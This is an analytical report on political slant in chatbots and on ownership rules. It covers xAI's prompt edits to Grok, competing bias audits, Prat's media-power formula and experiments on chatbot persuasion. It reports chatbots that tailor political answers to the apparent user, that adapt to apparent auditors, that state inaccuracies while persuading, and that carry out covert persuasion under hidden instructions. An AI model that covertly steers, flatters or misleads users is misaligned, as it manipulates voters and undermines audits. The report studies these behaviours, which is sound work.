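By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to more than half of the 41 questions to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). Heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that the first update after the antisemitic posts shifted the answers sharply left, and that xAI reversed this within days. On 15 July the company restored Grok's permission to be politically incorrect.

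The Times also tested Unprompted Grok, which xAI sold to businesses without these editorial instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral than those of the public version on X, and close to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is the best evidence that the public version's slant came largely from a few sentences in the prompt.

The third that moved left suggests that a prompt gives only imprecise control. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the Times that Grok is "not that easy to control" and still criticises Musk daily, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025). The test used only 41 questions, so the proportions could well shift on a different list. The method also depends on having the right prompts. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noticed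 that xAI's published prompt history never included the line about offending politically correct people, which xAI blamed for the 8 July posts. Anyone rebuilding Grok from that history would therefore leave the line out.

### Published prompts and Grok in 2026

For a while xAI was more open about its prompts than most rivals. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited it with regularly releasing the full text for several versions of Grok, while Google DeepMind and Meta published nothing comparable for their leading models. But xAI employees had to copy each new prompt to GitHub by hand. Willison had urged the company to automate this after the July discrepancy.

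The updates then seem to have stopped, about six months after the company made its voluntary promise under pressure in May 2025. In September 2026 the GitHub page of SpaceXAI, as the company now calls itself there, showed that its collection of Grok prompts had last changed on 18 November 2025. The company had since moved on to Grok 4.3 and later models. Unless it left its instructions unchanged for ten months, the public copy is out of date.

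xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, Grokipedia, gives another view of its output. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) had a panel of language models compare the political neutrality of the two encyclopedias, and even Grok rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia.

### Other companies and governments

American politicians on the right suspect every AI company of doing what xAI did. Vice President JD Vance has said that the people building AI will push their politics into every answer. Molloy (2026), in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, replies that Musk is the one who has been caught doing this. No public evidence as good as the evidence about Musk shows the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta ordering a change to protect themselves or promote a party. Brookings researchers gave seven chatbots political quizzes and found that those other than Grok hadn't shifted much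 in response to the change of power in Washington.

The difference may partly reflect what people can see. Grok's mistakes appeared in public threads, and in February anyone who asked could read its prompt. An equivalent line in Gemini's or Meta's unpublished prompt would affect only private conversations. Other chatbot companies do change their products without notice. Platformer points to an unannounced update in the spring of 2025 that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and to many small patches in Claude's 17,000-word system prompt. Because Claude's training data ended before Trump took office, one patch told it that he was president. Both changes are harmless from the point of view of media law, but an owner would make a political change through the same channel.

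Some restrictions have political effects whatever the company intended. Google's consumer chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but 19% in English, according to research cited in Timoneda's *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026). The figures don't show whether the cause was concern about Russian law, concern about errors, or a badly tuned filter.

In China the state sets the limits on political answers. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require chatbots to uphold official values and forbid content that endangers national unity. A Chinese owner could not lawfully offer a more candid chatbot there. Standard audits can easily miss this kind of control. Timoneda tested the Chinese model DeepSeek on Catalan independence and found that it agreed with most users, whichever side they took, but none of the study's topics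 concerned China. Timoneda also ran a downloaded copy of the model, which would bypass any filter that DeepSeek applies on its own website. To detect state censorship, an auditor would have to ask about subjects the state cares about, preferably in more than one language.

### Why audits of slant disagree

Four tests published within a year reached very different results about the same companies. Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"* reports that Anthropic's test of November 2025 gave each model pairs of political requests, one written from the left and one from the right, and an automated grader compared the two replies. In June 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six models and recorded whether each answer gave arguments from the left, the right or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*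 summarises that test. Timoneda held 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems and, in those about abortion, asked whether it should be legal. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in American elections and told them to name one candidate.

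| Test | What the figure measures | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Even-handedness between paired requests | 89% (GPT-5) | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5) | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 96% (Grok 4) |
| Washington Post | Answers with left-leaning arguments only | 80% (GPT-5.5) | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 40% (Grok 4.3) |
| Timoneda | Abortion answers that took no position | 7% (GPT-5.5) | 92% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 100% (Gemma 4) | 85% (Grok 4.3) |
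| Convovo | Party of the candidates chosen | 97% Democratic (GPT-6.1 Sol) | Not tested | Not tested | 92% Republican (Grok 4.7) |

Anthropic's test measures consistency, so a model that writes equally good essays for and against a tax cut scores well even if it would favour one side when asked for its opinion. That is how Grok 4 could score 96% a few months after the July incidents. Meta's Llama 4 came last with 66%. Anthropic separately scored whether replies acknowledged opposing views, and Claude Opus 4.1 led with only 46%, followed by Grok 4 with 34%, according to eWeek's *Anthropic*. According to Timoneda, OpenAI's test uses about 500 prompts in five versions with different political slants and grades the answers for bias.

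Companies have an interest in the results of such tests, but two competitors scored better than Anthropic's own models on its test, and Anthropic published the questions and the grader so that others could rerun it. It also acknowledged that there is no agreed definition of political bias. Both companies' tests stop after a single question and answer, while most political conversations go on longer.

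The Post measured whether answers were one-sided. Gemini did best, giving both sides 93% of the time, and was the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer new territory. The Decoder points out that such a measure can penalise a model for siding with the scientific consensus or with basic rights. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave left-only answers more often than right-only ones. On trans rights it took an exclusively right-wing position that matched Musk's. The Decoder suspects deliberate intervention, which is plausible, but a single topic is weak evidence. The right-wing platform Gab says it built its chatbot, Arya, on "conservative principles", yet Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. An owner's declared politics can therefore be a poor guide to what its chatbot says.

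Convovo's forced-choice test produced the most lopsided results, and *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) gives the counts. The researchers asked each model about 479 races three times, with web search switched on. GPT named a major-party candidate 1,111 times and chose the Democrat in 1,082 of those answers, while Grok chose the Republican in 952 out of 1,038. The percentages leave out refusals, of which GPT had 313 and Grok 375. A slight preference in every race would produce the same result as a strong one, so the figures show how consistently each model leaned, not how strongly. GPT still picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok still picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

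The sources that Grok found may explain part of its lean. Its search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers, the website of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23%, and X in 41%. When the researchers turned search off and supplied the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. The researchers changed two things at once, but the refusals suggest that Grok's picks depended on searching. That dependence may also help explain why a model family with so many left-only answers on policy could recommend Republicans so consistently. OpenAI objected that the test didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT, and Convovo itself found that both consumer apps refused the question. The result is therefore better evidence about products that other companies build on these models than about what ordinary users see.

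Results also depend on who is judging. A Stanford study used members of the public as judges, and both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). Timoneda used two language models, which agreed on 94% of classifications, and had a human check 700 of the classifications. Other audits combine slant with other measures of quality. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots and concluded that 90% of answers about elections failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection" (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms*). That figure doesn't show how many of the answers were biased.

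Results depend just as much on where the centre is set. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that chatbots given a candidate test from the 2022 Danish election all landed at the centre or to its left by Danish standards. The same answers could look further left in the United States, where most people have long supported the death penalty, which GPT and DeepSeek argued against. Questionnaires can also be lopsided. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found 36 right-leaning statements and only 20 left-leaning ones among the 62 items of the Political Compass, the most commonly used test. The paper also argues that models partly adapt their answers to who seems to be asking, so an audit also measures how a model responds to someone who appears to be a researcher.

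The tests agree more on the direction of slant than on its size. GPT models lean left in every comparison that could show a lean, and Grok is to the right of its rivals in the Post's and Convovo's tests. A regulator could use such evidence to justify looking more closely at a company. A legal limit on slant would be harder to set, because whether a company exceeded it would depend largely on which test was used, and companies could train their models to pass that test.

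### What outsiders cannot observe

A chatbot can tailor its slant to the person asking. In Timoneda's experiment, scripted users revealed their politics over several messages before asking the question. On a scale from 0 (abortion illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), GPT's answers averaged 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and almost never for anyone else. On climate change, four of the six systems gave nearly the same answer to everyone. Grok's agreement with the scientific consensus averaged 9.64 out of 10 when it had no information about the user, but 6.78 when the user was a strong sceptic.

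None of these users could have noticed the difference, because each would have seen only one conversation. The study used invented people with plain opinions, whereas real users may have given a chatbot months of history, which an outsider can't reproduce without their consent. Chatbots usually accommodate users in this way because their training rewards agreeable answers, so it isn't evidence of an owner's plan. But an owner who wanted to reach one group of voters could exploit it, and tests with anonymous questions would find little.

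Changes made in training are also hard to catch because an overall score can hide them. Timoneda had saved conversations with Grok 3 from February 2026 and compared them with Grok 4.3 in July. When Grok 3 took a position on abortion with strongly liberal users, it agreed with them, averaging 9.2. Grok 4.3 averaged between 3.9 and 4.7 with the same users, while strongly conservative users still got conservative answers, averaging 0.83. Both versions refused most of the time, so these averages rest on few answers. If an auditor had counted refusals as neutral, the overall score would have fallen only from 5.10 to 4.72, and the change would have looked like noise. Timoneda could not determine whether xAI intended the change, and nobody can repeat the comparison because Grok 3 is no longer available.

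Regular testing would help. During the 2024 US campaign, researchers put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost every day and collected more than 16 million responses (Fortune, 2025). Testing on that scale might catch an instruction that lasts only a few days, though the May 2025 insertion was added and removed within a day. It would still cover only the version of the model that the company supplied to testers. According to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026), Convovo's researchers noticed that some of their requests to Grok contained additional instructions they couldn't see. xAI's published collection had included text of this sort for developers in 2025, so its presence doesn't necessarily indicate wrongdoing. But by October 2026 the published copy was almost a year old, and the researchers couldn't look up what the instructions said.

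## How much of the public's news passes through a few chatbots

A slanted chatbot can influence an election only if people ask it about politics. Total user figures are a poor measure of that, because they include people who only want help with homework, recipes or computer code. Far fewer people say in surveys that they use chatbots for news.

### Total use and use for news

In 2025, 34% of people in six countries used generative AI each week, up from 18% a year earlier, according to the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*. ChatGPT was well ahead of other tools, at 22%. People most often used these systems to look for information, which could mean anything from a train time to a party's tax policy.

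The Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, asks about news separately in its annual Digital News Report. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the 2026 edition, reports that 10% of people worldwide had used a chatbot for news in the previous week, up from 7% in 2025. Only 1% called AI their main source of news. Most of the growth came from Asia, Africa, Latin America, and southern and eastern Europe. In the United States and Britain, weekly use for news stayed flat at 6% and 4%, Press Gazette reported. According to Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), British adults are adopting AI tools rapidly, so they must mostly be using them for purposes other than news.

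Election surveys find more people consulting AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and NORC. In the poll, 21% said they had used or planned to use AI before the midterm elections to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and 10% to decide whom to vote for.

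| What the survey counted | Where and when | Share of adults | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any generative AI in the past week | Six countries, 2025 | 34% | Reuters Institute |
| ChatGPT in the past week, for any purpose | Six countries, 2025 | 22% | Reuters Institute |
| A chatbot for news in the past week | Worldwide, 2026 | 10% | Reuters Institute |
| A chatbot for news in the past week | United States, 2026 | 6% | Press Gazette |
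| A chatbot for news in the past week | Britain, 2026 | 4% | Press Gazette |
| AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, past or planned | United States, September 2026 | 21% | Labow |
| AI to decide whom to vote for, past or planned | United States, September 2026 | 10% | Labow |

The AP-NORC figure is higher than the weekly one partly because it includes people who asked a single question at any point in the campaign, or who only intended to ask one. An earlier Change Research poll with different wording found less interest. Of the 1,892 people surveyed in May, 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68% for news articles and 53% for social media, according to caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*. Both polls suggest that chatbots are one source among several for a minority of voters.

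That minority is younger and more political than average. The Reuters Institute found that 17% of the youngest age group used chatbots for news, compared with 5% of the oldest. Use was 19% among people extremely interested in news and 7% among those with little interest. It was also high on the far left (16%) and the far right (15%). Many of these people get a lot of news elsewhere and already know how they will vote, so a chatbot's owner would find them hard to sway.

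The 10% figure probably understates how many people read news written by AI, because it covers only standalone chatbots. Lewandowski (2026), who studies search engines, points out that search and chatbots are merging, with Google putting AI answers on its results pages and ChatGPT linking to web pages. By March 2026 Google had introduced AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, in every country the Digital News Report covered except France. Google withholds them from some searches about breaking news but shows them for background questions. Someone who reads an AI Overview may well tell a pollster that she used a search engine.

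Readers who stop at the chatbot's answer depend on it more than those who open the original articles. In 27 countries, 9% of all respondents said they used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the news source. By their own account, more than half of these users don't regularly look at the source. Those who do click are more likely than users of search or social media to say they want to verify what they read.

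### What an ownership cap would count

An ownership cap needs a unit of measurement. The American television cap is based on the number of households an owner's stations can reach, and the French newspaper cap is based on circulation. A legislator might measure chatbots by audience share, time spent or revenue, but all three would give misleading results.

A cap on audience share has to specify which audience it measures. ChatGPT has a large share of chatbot use but a small share of news use, so a cap on chatbot use could restrict it even if its share of news use stayed trivial. News surveys also don't measure shares. The Reuters Institute lets respondents tick every brand they used in the past week, so its percentages add up to more than 100. They show each outlet's reach, and they count a person's only source of news the same as one of ten sources she uses.

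Time spent is a reasonably good measure of a news provider's importance in television. Ofcom estimates that British adults spend 61 minutes a day on news. But people often use chatbots to save time, and 39% of those who use one for news said it was faster than the alternatives. If a three-sentence answer replaced three articles, measuring time would make the chatbot's owner look less important, even though the answer had become the reader's only account of the event. Someone would also have to go through private conversations and decide which parts were news.

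Revenue is the worst measure of a chatbot owner's influence over the news. AI companies earn money from subscriptions and from businesses that use their models for programming and other work, and no part of that income corresponds to news. A company could exceed a revenue cap because its coding tool sold well, while an owner who gave away a partisan chatbot could stay under it.

The FCC faced a related problem in 2003, when it tried to combine different media in one Diversity Index. It gave television 33.8% of the total weight, newspapers 28.8%, radio 24.9% and the internet 12.5%, then divided each portion equally among the outlets in a market. In New York, the *Staten Island Advance* therefore counted as much as the *New York Times*. A federal appeals court struck the index down, as the economist Andrea Prat recounts in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media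 Plurality in the Digital Age* (2020). He argues that regulators should start by asking where individual voters get their political news.

### Prat's measure of media power

*Media Power* (Prat 2018) defines a media organisation's power as its ability to make voters choose differently from how they would have chosen after unbiased reporting. To calculate this power, Prat first divides each voter's attention equally among the sources she follows, so a voter who follows four gives each a quarter. A source's attention share, *a*, is the average of these fractions across all voters, counting those who don't use it as zero. An owner's attention share is the sum of the shares of all the sources he controls.

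The next step converts attention into votes. Kennedy and Prat (2019), in *Where do people get their news?*, give a simple derivation. Suppose that candidate B would win a share *s* of the vote if all coverage were fair. An owner with attention share *a* then puts everything behind candidate A, and wins over that fraction of the electorate. B keeps only (1 − *a*) × *s*. The two candidates tie when

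(1 − *a*) × *s* = 1/2, so *s* = 1 / (2(1 − *a*)).

With fair coverage, B would have led by *s* − (1 − *s*), or 2*s* − 1. Substituting the value of *s* gives the owner's power:

power = *a* / (1 − *a*), up to a maximum of 1.

An owner with 20% of attention could overcome a lead of 25 percentage points, and one with half could decide any election.

These numbers are deliberately pessimistic. *Media Power*, the working-paper version (Prat 2015), assumes an owner who wants one candidate to win and doesn't care about profit or reputation. It also assumes that voters take the slanted coverage at face value and don't switch to another outlet, and that no rival slants its coverage the other way. In the formula, each voter remembers a single news item, drawn at random from everything her sources report. If voters instead absorbed a lot of news, an outlet that reached less than half of them would have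 no power by this measure. Prat also calculated the worst mixture of attentive and inattentive voters, which roughly doubled the American figures but left the ranking of companies almost unchanged.

A milder version assumes that only a fraction *v* of voters are naive and the rest can't be manipulated. Power then becomes *va* / (1 − *va*). Prat estimated *v* from earlier studies of real elections. A study of Fox News had found that its arrival changed votes, which implied that about 91% of voters couldn't be manipulated. Studies of newspapers had found no effect. The right value of *v* for a chatbot could therefore depend on whether its answers persuade people as television does or as print does.

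Under the simple formula, News Corp, which then owned Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal*, could have overturned a lead of 22 points in the United States in 2012. Comcast could have overturned 15 points and Time Warner 12. Kennedy and Prat later applied the measure to survey data from 36 countries and found that the leading organisation in an average country held about 12% of attention. The BBC had the highest share, 34%, which gives it a theoretical power of about 52 points.

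British regulators have used attention shares in a merger case. In 2017, Rupert Murdoch's 21st Century Fox tried to buy all of the broadcaster Sky. Sky held about 6% of British news attention, and Murdoch's newspapers held about 3%. The European Commission found no competition problem, but the Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's merger regulator, found that the deal could harm plurality and recommended allowing it only if Fox sold Sky News. The combined share of roughly 10% is a rough benchmark for chatbots, although the regulator was judging one merger and didn't set a general limit.

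### The measure applied to chatbots

No survey cited above reports news use for each chatbot, so this estimate combines figures. In 2025, 22% of adults used ChatGPT, about two-thirds of the 34% who used any generative AI. If ChatGPT has the same share of the 10% who get news from chatbots, about 6.5% of adults use it for news each week. Suppose each of them also follows four other sources and gives ChatGPT a fifth of their attention. Its attention share is then 6.5% × 1/5, or 1.3%, and its power is 0.013 / 0.987, or about 1.3 percentage points.

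Suppose one in twenty chatbot news users, or 0.5% of adults, relies on one small chatbot. The last column of the table assumes that a quarter of voters are naive.

| Case | Adults who use it for news | Attention share | Lead it could erase, everyone naive | Lead it could erase, a quarter naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading chatbot today | 6.5% | 1.3% | 1.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Leading chatbot, twice the news users | 13% | 2.6% | 2.7 points | 0.7 points |
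| Small chatbot today | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.1 points | Under 0.1 points |
| Small chatbot, twice the news users | 1% | 0.2% | 0.2 points | Under 0.1 points |
| Leading chatbot, twice the users, each with only one other source | 13% | 6.5% | 7.0 points | 1.7 points |

The leading chatbot has only about a ninth of the attention that the top news organisation had in an average country in 2017. If twice as many people used it for news, its power would slightly more than double but remain far below the level that worried the British merger regulator. It would reach 10% of attention if half of all adults used it for news as one of five sources, or if a fifth used it as one of two. The bottom row shows that a chatbot gains power when its users stop reading newspapers, even if it attracts nobody new, so a regulator should also watch which news sources people give up.

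Treating all ChatGPT use as news use would overstate its power. If all of the 22% who used ChatGPT in a week counted as news users, its attention share would be 4.4% and its power 4.6 points, more than three times the estimate in the table. The AP-NORC poll also suggests a higher estimate, since 21% of Americans had consulted or planned to consult AI on the election. Two-thirds of them would be 14% of adults, close to the doubled case, though many may have asked only once.

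The formula may overstate the power of chatbots. Kennedy and Prat note that attention should ideally count for more when it comes from voters who might change their minds, and people who get news from chatbots are unusually common at the political extremes. They are also heavy news consumers, who may follow many more than four other sources.

In another respect, the formula probably understates a chatbot owner's influence. Prat's model assumes that an owner's bias doesn't change the influence of rival outlets, but chatbots also affect how people judge those outlets. In the Reuters Institute survey, 42% of those who used chatbots for news asked follow-up questions about it, and 33% asked whether a source was reliable. If a reader asks about a newspaper investigation and the chatbot's system prompt tells it to assume that the media are biased, as Grok's did in July 2025, the owner can reduce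 the reader's trust in an article he doesn't control. The article would still count entirely toward the newspaper's attention share.

Prat faced a similar problem with Google News, which mostly passed on other companies' reporting. He counted it as a separate source and acknowledged that this might overstate the power of new media and understate that of the original publishers. Counting a chatbot as a separate source is easier to defend, because its owner's system rewrites the reporting.

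### Where chatbots get their news

Several chatbots with different owners would add less plurality if they all repeated the same few outlets. The evidence that they do is mixed. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems ran more than 4,600 queries through Google's ordinary search and four AI search systems from Google and OpenAI. The AI systems often cited less-known websites, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots use different sources than Google search*. The queries ranged from politics to product reviews, so the result may not hold for news alone. An obscure website can also be a worse source than a famous one, so citing more sites isn't necessarily an improvement.

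Convovo's test of Grok found more concentration, with one Christian conservative voter guide appearing in more than a third of the answers, but the test covered one type of question and one company's model. A broader audit would need to reflect how people ask chatbots about politics. *Zwischen Suchmaschine und Gesprächspartner* (2026), a study by the German state media regulator Medienanstalt NRW, looks at whether people type keywords or full questions and how often the chatbot searches the web in the background. Both could affect which sources appear.

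The supply of journalism could narrow even if chatbots cite it fairly. In October 2025, Lewandowski completed a report for the German media authorities on how AI in search engines affects diversity of opinion (summarized in MedienWirtschaft's *Interessant*, 2026). He warned that traffic to the original publishers could fall drastically, and cited studies that measured losses of 18% to more than 50%. Such losses would hurt, because search engines bring the websites of *Die Zeit* and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* about a third of their visits, according to slides Lewandowski (2026) prepared for a conference panel in May.

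Campaign groups get an even larger share of their visitors from search, at 41% for Greenpeace's German site and 57% for Amnesty's. But they don't need visitors to fund what they write. Lewandowski expects publishers to produce less while parties and lobby groups go on supplying material. Chatbots would then draw more of their political information from groups with a stake in the issues, whatever the chatbots' owners wanted. A limit on ownership wouldn't prevent this, because the problem is newspapers' income.

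### Owners with both a chatbot and a social network

Three of the five leading chatbots belong to owners who also control a large channel for news. Musk has Grok, X and Grokipedia, Zuckerberg has Meta's assistant along with Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and Google has Gemini, its search engine and YouTube. Gab, which runs the chatbot Arya, also combines the two on a much smaller scale.

Meta and Google's older services matter far more for news than their chatbots do. According to Ofcom, Meta reaches 39% of British adults with news, second only to the BBC at 67%, and Google reaches 34%, the same as the broadcaster ITV. Both companies mostly carry other publishers' journalism, but they decide how prominent it is. News use on Facebook grew again after a change to its algorithm gave publishers' posts more prominence, Press Gazette reported in its coverage of the 2026 Digital News Report.

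Prat's formula can be used to estimate how much a chatbot would add to a media owner's power. A hypothetical network with 10% of the public's news attention has a power of 11.1 points. If its owner also controlled a chatbot with the 1.3% share estimated for ChatGPT, the combined share would be 11.3% and the power 12.7 points. The chatbot would add 1.6 points, slightly more than its power alone. The small chatbot in the example would add only about 0.1 points.

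That arithmetic leaves out how the network and the chatbot help each other. A network can introduce a chatbot to people who would never have looked for one. In its 2025 survey, the Reuters Institute found a wide age gap in ChatGPT use but almost none for Meta AI and Grok, probably because both are built into products that people already use. The network also supplies the chatbot with material, as X does for Grok, and Grok's replies then appear in public threads on X. An owner who wanted to spread a claim could promote it on the network and have the chatbot confirm it to anyone who asked.

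Existing rules barely cover these combinations. In 2020 Prat pointed out that nothing in the FCC's ownership rules would stop Facebook, then the second-largest source of news in the United States, from buying Fox News, the largest. He supports a separate plurality review for media mergers that would push the merged company's share of attention past a threshold. Such a review could stop a chatbot company from buying a television network, but it would have done little to prevent the three combinations that already exist. Google and Meta developed their chatbots themselves, and when xAI merged with X, Musk already controlled both, so the deal didn't increase any owner's share of attention.

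## Experiments on whether a slanted chatbot changes opinions and whether disclosure helps

Prat's formula depends heavily on how many voters believe what a source tells them, which he had to estimate from studies of television and newspapers. Experiments on chatbots now provide more direct evidence. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, in which a voter receives a message and then accepts it. Most experimenters pay people to have a political conversation, which guarantees the first step, so their results provide little evidence of how often people have such conversations in ordinary life.

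### Chatbots instructed to persuade

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, 2025), reports the largest experiments. In them, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 10.5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, and Grok 3 by about 9. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

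Their results also show which of an owner's choices make a model persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o, similar in size but with different post-training, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times the computing power would add only 1.6 points. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. The most effective instruction was to supply plenty of information, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

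Chatbots seem to have more difficulty persuading people to support candidates than policies. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes experiments by David Rand and colleagues before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which a chatbot argued for one candidate. The American experiment had 2,306 participants, who knew that the AI would try to persuade them. A conversation of about six minutes moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. In all three countries, the models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-wing candidates, although they were instructed to stick to facts.

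In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), several of the *Science* researchers compared AI with skilled human persuaders, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. On British policy questions, AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. Much of this advantage came from volume, as AI wrote 294 words per reply and the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. People mostly could not tell AI's accurate claims from its inaccurate ones.

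When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They also warn that companies that build persuasive models could gain power, because those companies decide which positions the models argue for.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, so an owner's willingness to interfere is a poor guide to how much influence the interference would have.

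### Slant that users don't know about

An owner who used a chatbot to influence an election would probably not disclose it. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested hidden slant on 299 Americans, split almost evenly between Republicans and Democrats. Participants used GPT-3.5 to learn about obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, and to get advice on dividing a city's budget. Without telling them, the researchers had instructed some copies of the model to be liberal and others to be conservative.

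Democrats who used the conservative version of the chatbot cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points on average and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who used the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points. The two versions used much the same persuasive techniques but stressed different considerations, such as citizens' safety or fairness, and users can't fact-check a choice of emphasis. However, the sample was small, and the researchers measured opinions only minutes after the conversation.

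A chatbot's slant may have less influence when nobody has told it to take a side. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared models told to argue one side of an issue with the same models left to converse normally. The models told to argue a side moved opinions by more than 10 percentage points relative to the normal conversations. The models left to converse normally had no detectable effect, and the researchers could rule out any effect as large as the minimum they had defined in advance as meaningful. The left-wing lean that audits find in GPT models therefore doesn't prove that those models move their users to the left. This result favours rules aimed at owners' instructions over rules that require every answer to be balanced.

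Users may also like a chatbot that misleads them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked to a model that argued either for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Both versions changed people's beliefs substantially. Participants rated the model that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and came away with more trust in AI. Instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theory, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to take part. But a chatbot's owner decides whether it has such safeguards.

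### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The experiment that most closely resembles an owner covertly slanting a chatbot took place in the summer of 2026. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to the service. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups and paid them to keep using it for eight more weeks.

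In one group, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used the normal chatbot, but at the end one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it fits easily into conversations about jobs and money.

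Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely opinions vary), or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. The researchers also counted support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a yes vote in a referendum. By that measure, covert argument shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 95% confidence interval for the covert figure runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the effect could be zero.

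Covert persuasion worked poorly at both steps that Chen, Kalla and colleagues describe. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had never encountered the topic, so the researchers gave all participants an economic news story and suggested topics for discussion. Even then, 40% of the covert group never saw an argument about basic income. The arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation that included one, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many conversations containing persuasive arguments but were no more persuaded.

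Timing may explain part of the difference, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards. Among people who had given the chatbot a chance to influence them covertly within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was about 0.1 standard deviations. That was nearly three times the overall covert effect but less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

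An owner has a better chance of changing users' opinions when they raise the subject themselves. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had instructed to praise social media to some users and give others a balanced account. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, almost five times the effect of covert slant on opinions about basic income, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. This result is probably a better guide than the basic income one to what happens when a voter asks a slanted chatbot about a policy.

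Elections or voting came up in only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. This is compatible with the AP-NORC poll, in which 21% of Americans had used or planned to use AI to learn about the election, because one person may have hundreds of conversations during a campaign.

### What one point could mean in a close election

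Suppose the owner of a chatbot covertly favours candidate A over candidate B. Let *u* be the share of voters who use the chatbot, *h* the share of those users who don't already support A, and *d* the shift towards A among them, in percentage points. A gains *u* × *h* × *d* points of the vote and B loses the same amount, so the gap between them changes by twice as much:

change in lead = 2 × *u* × *h* × *d*.

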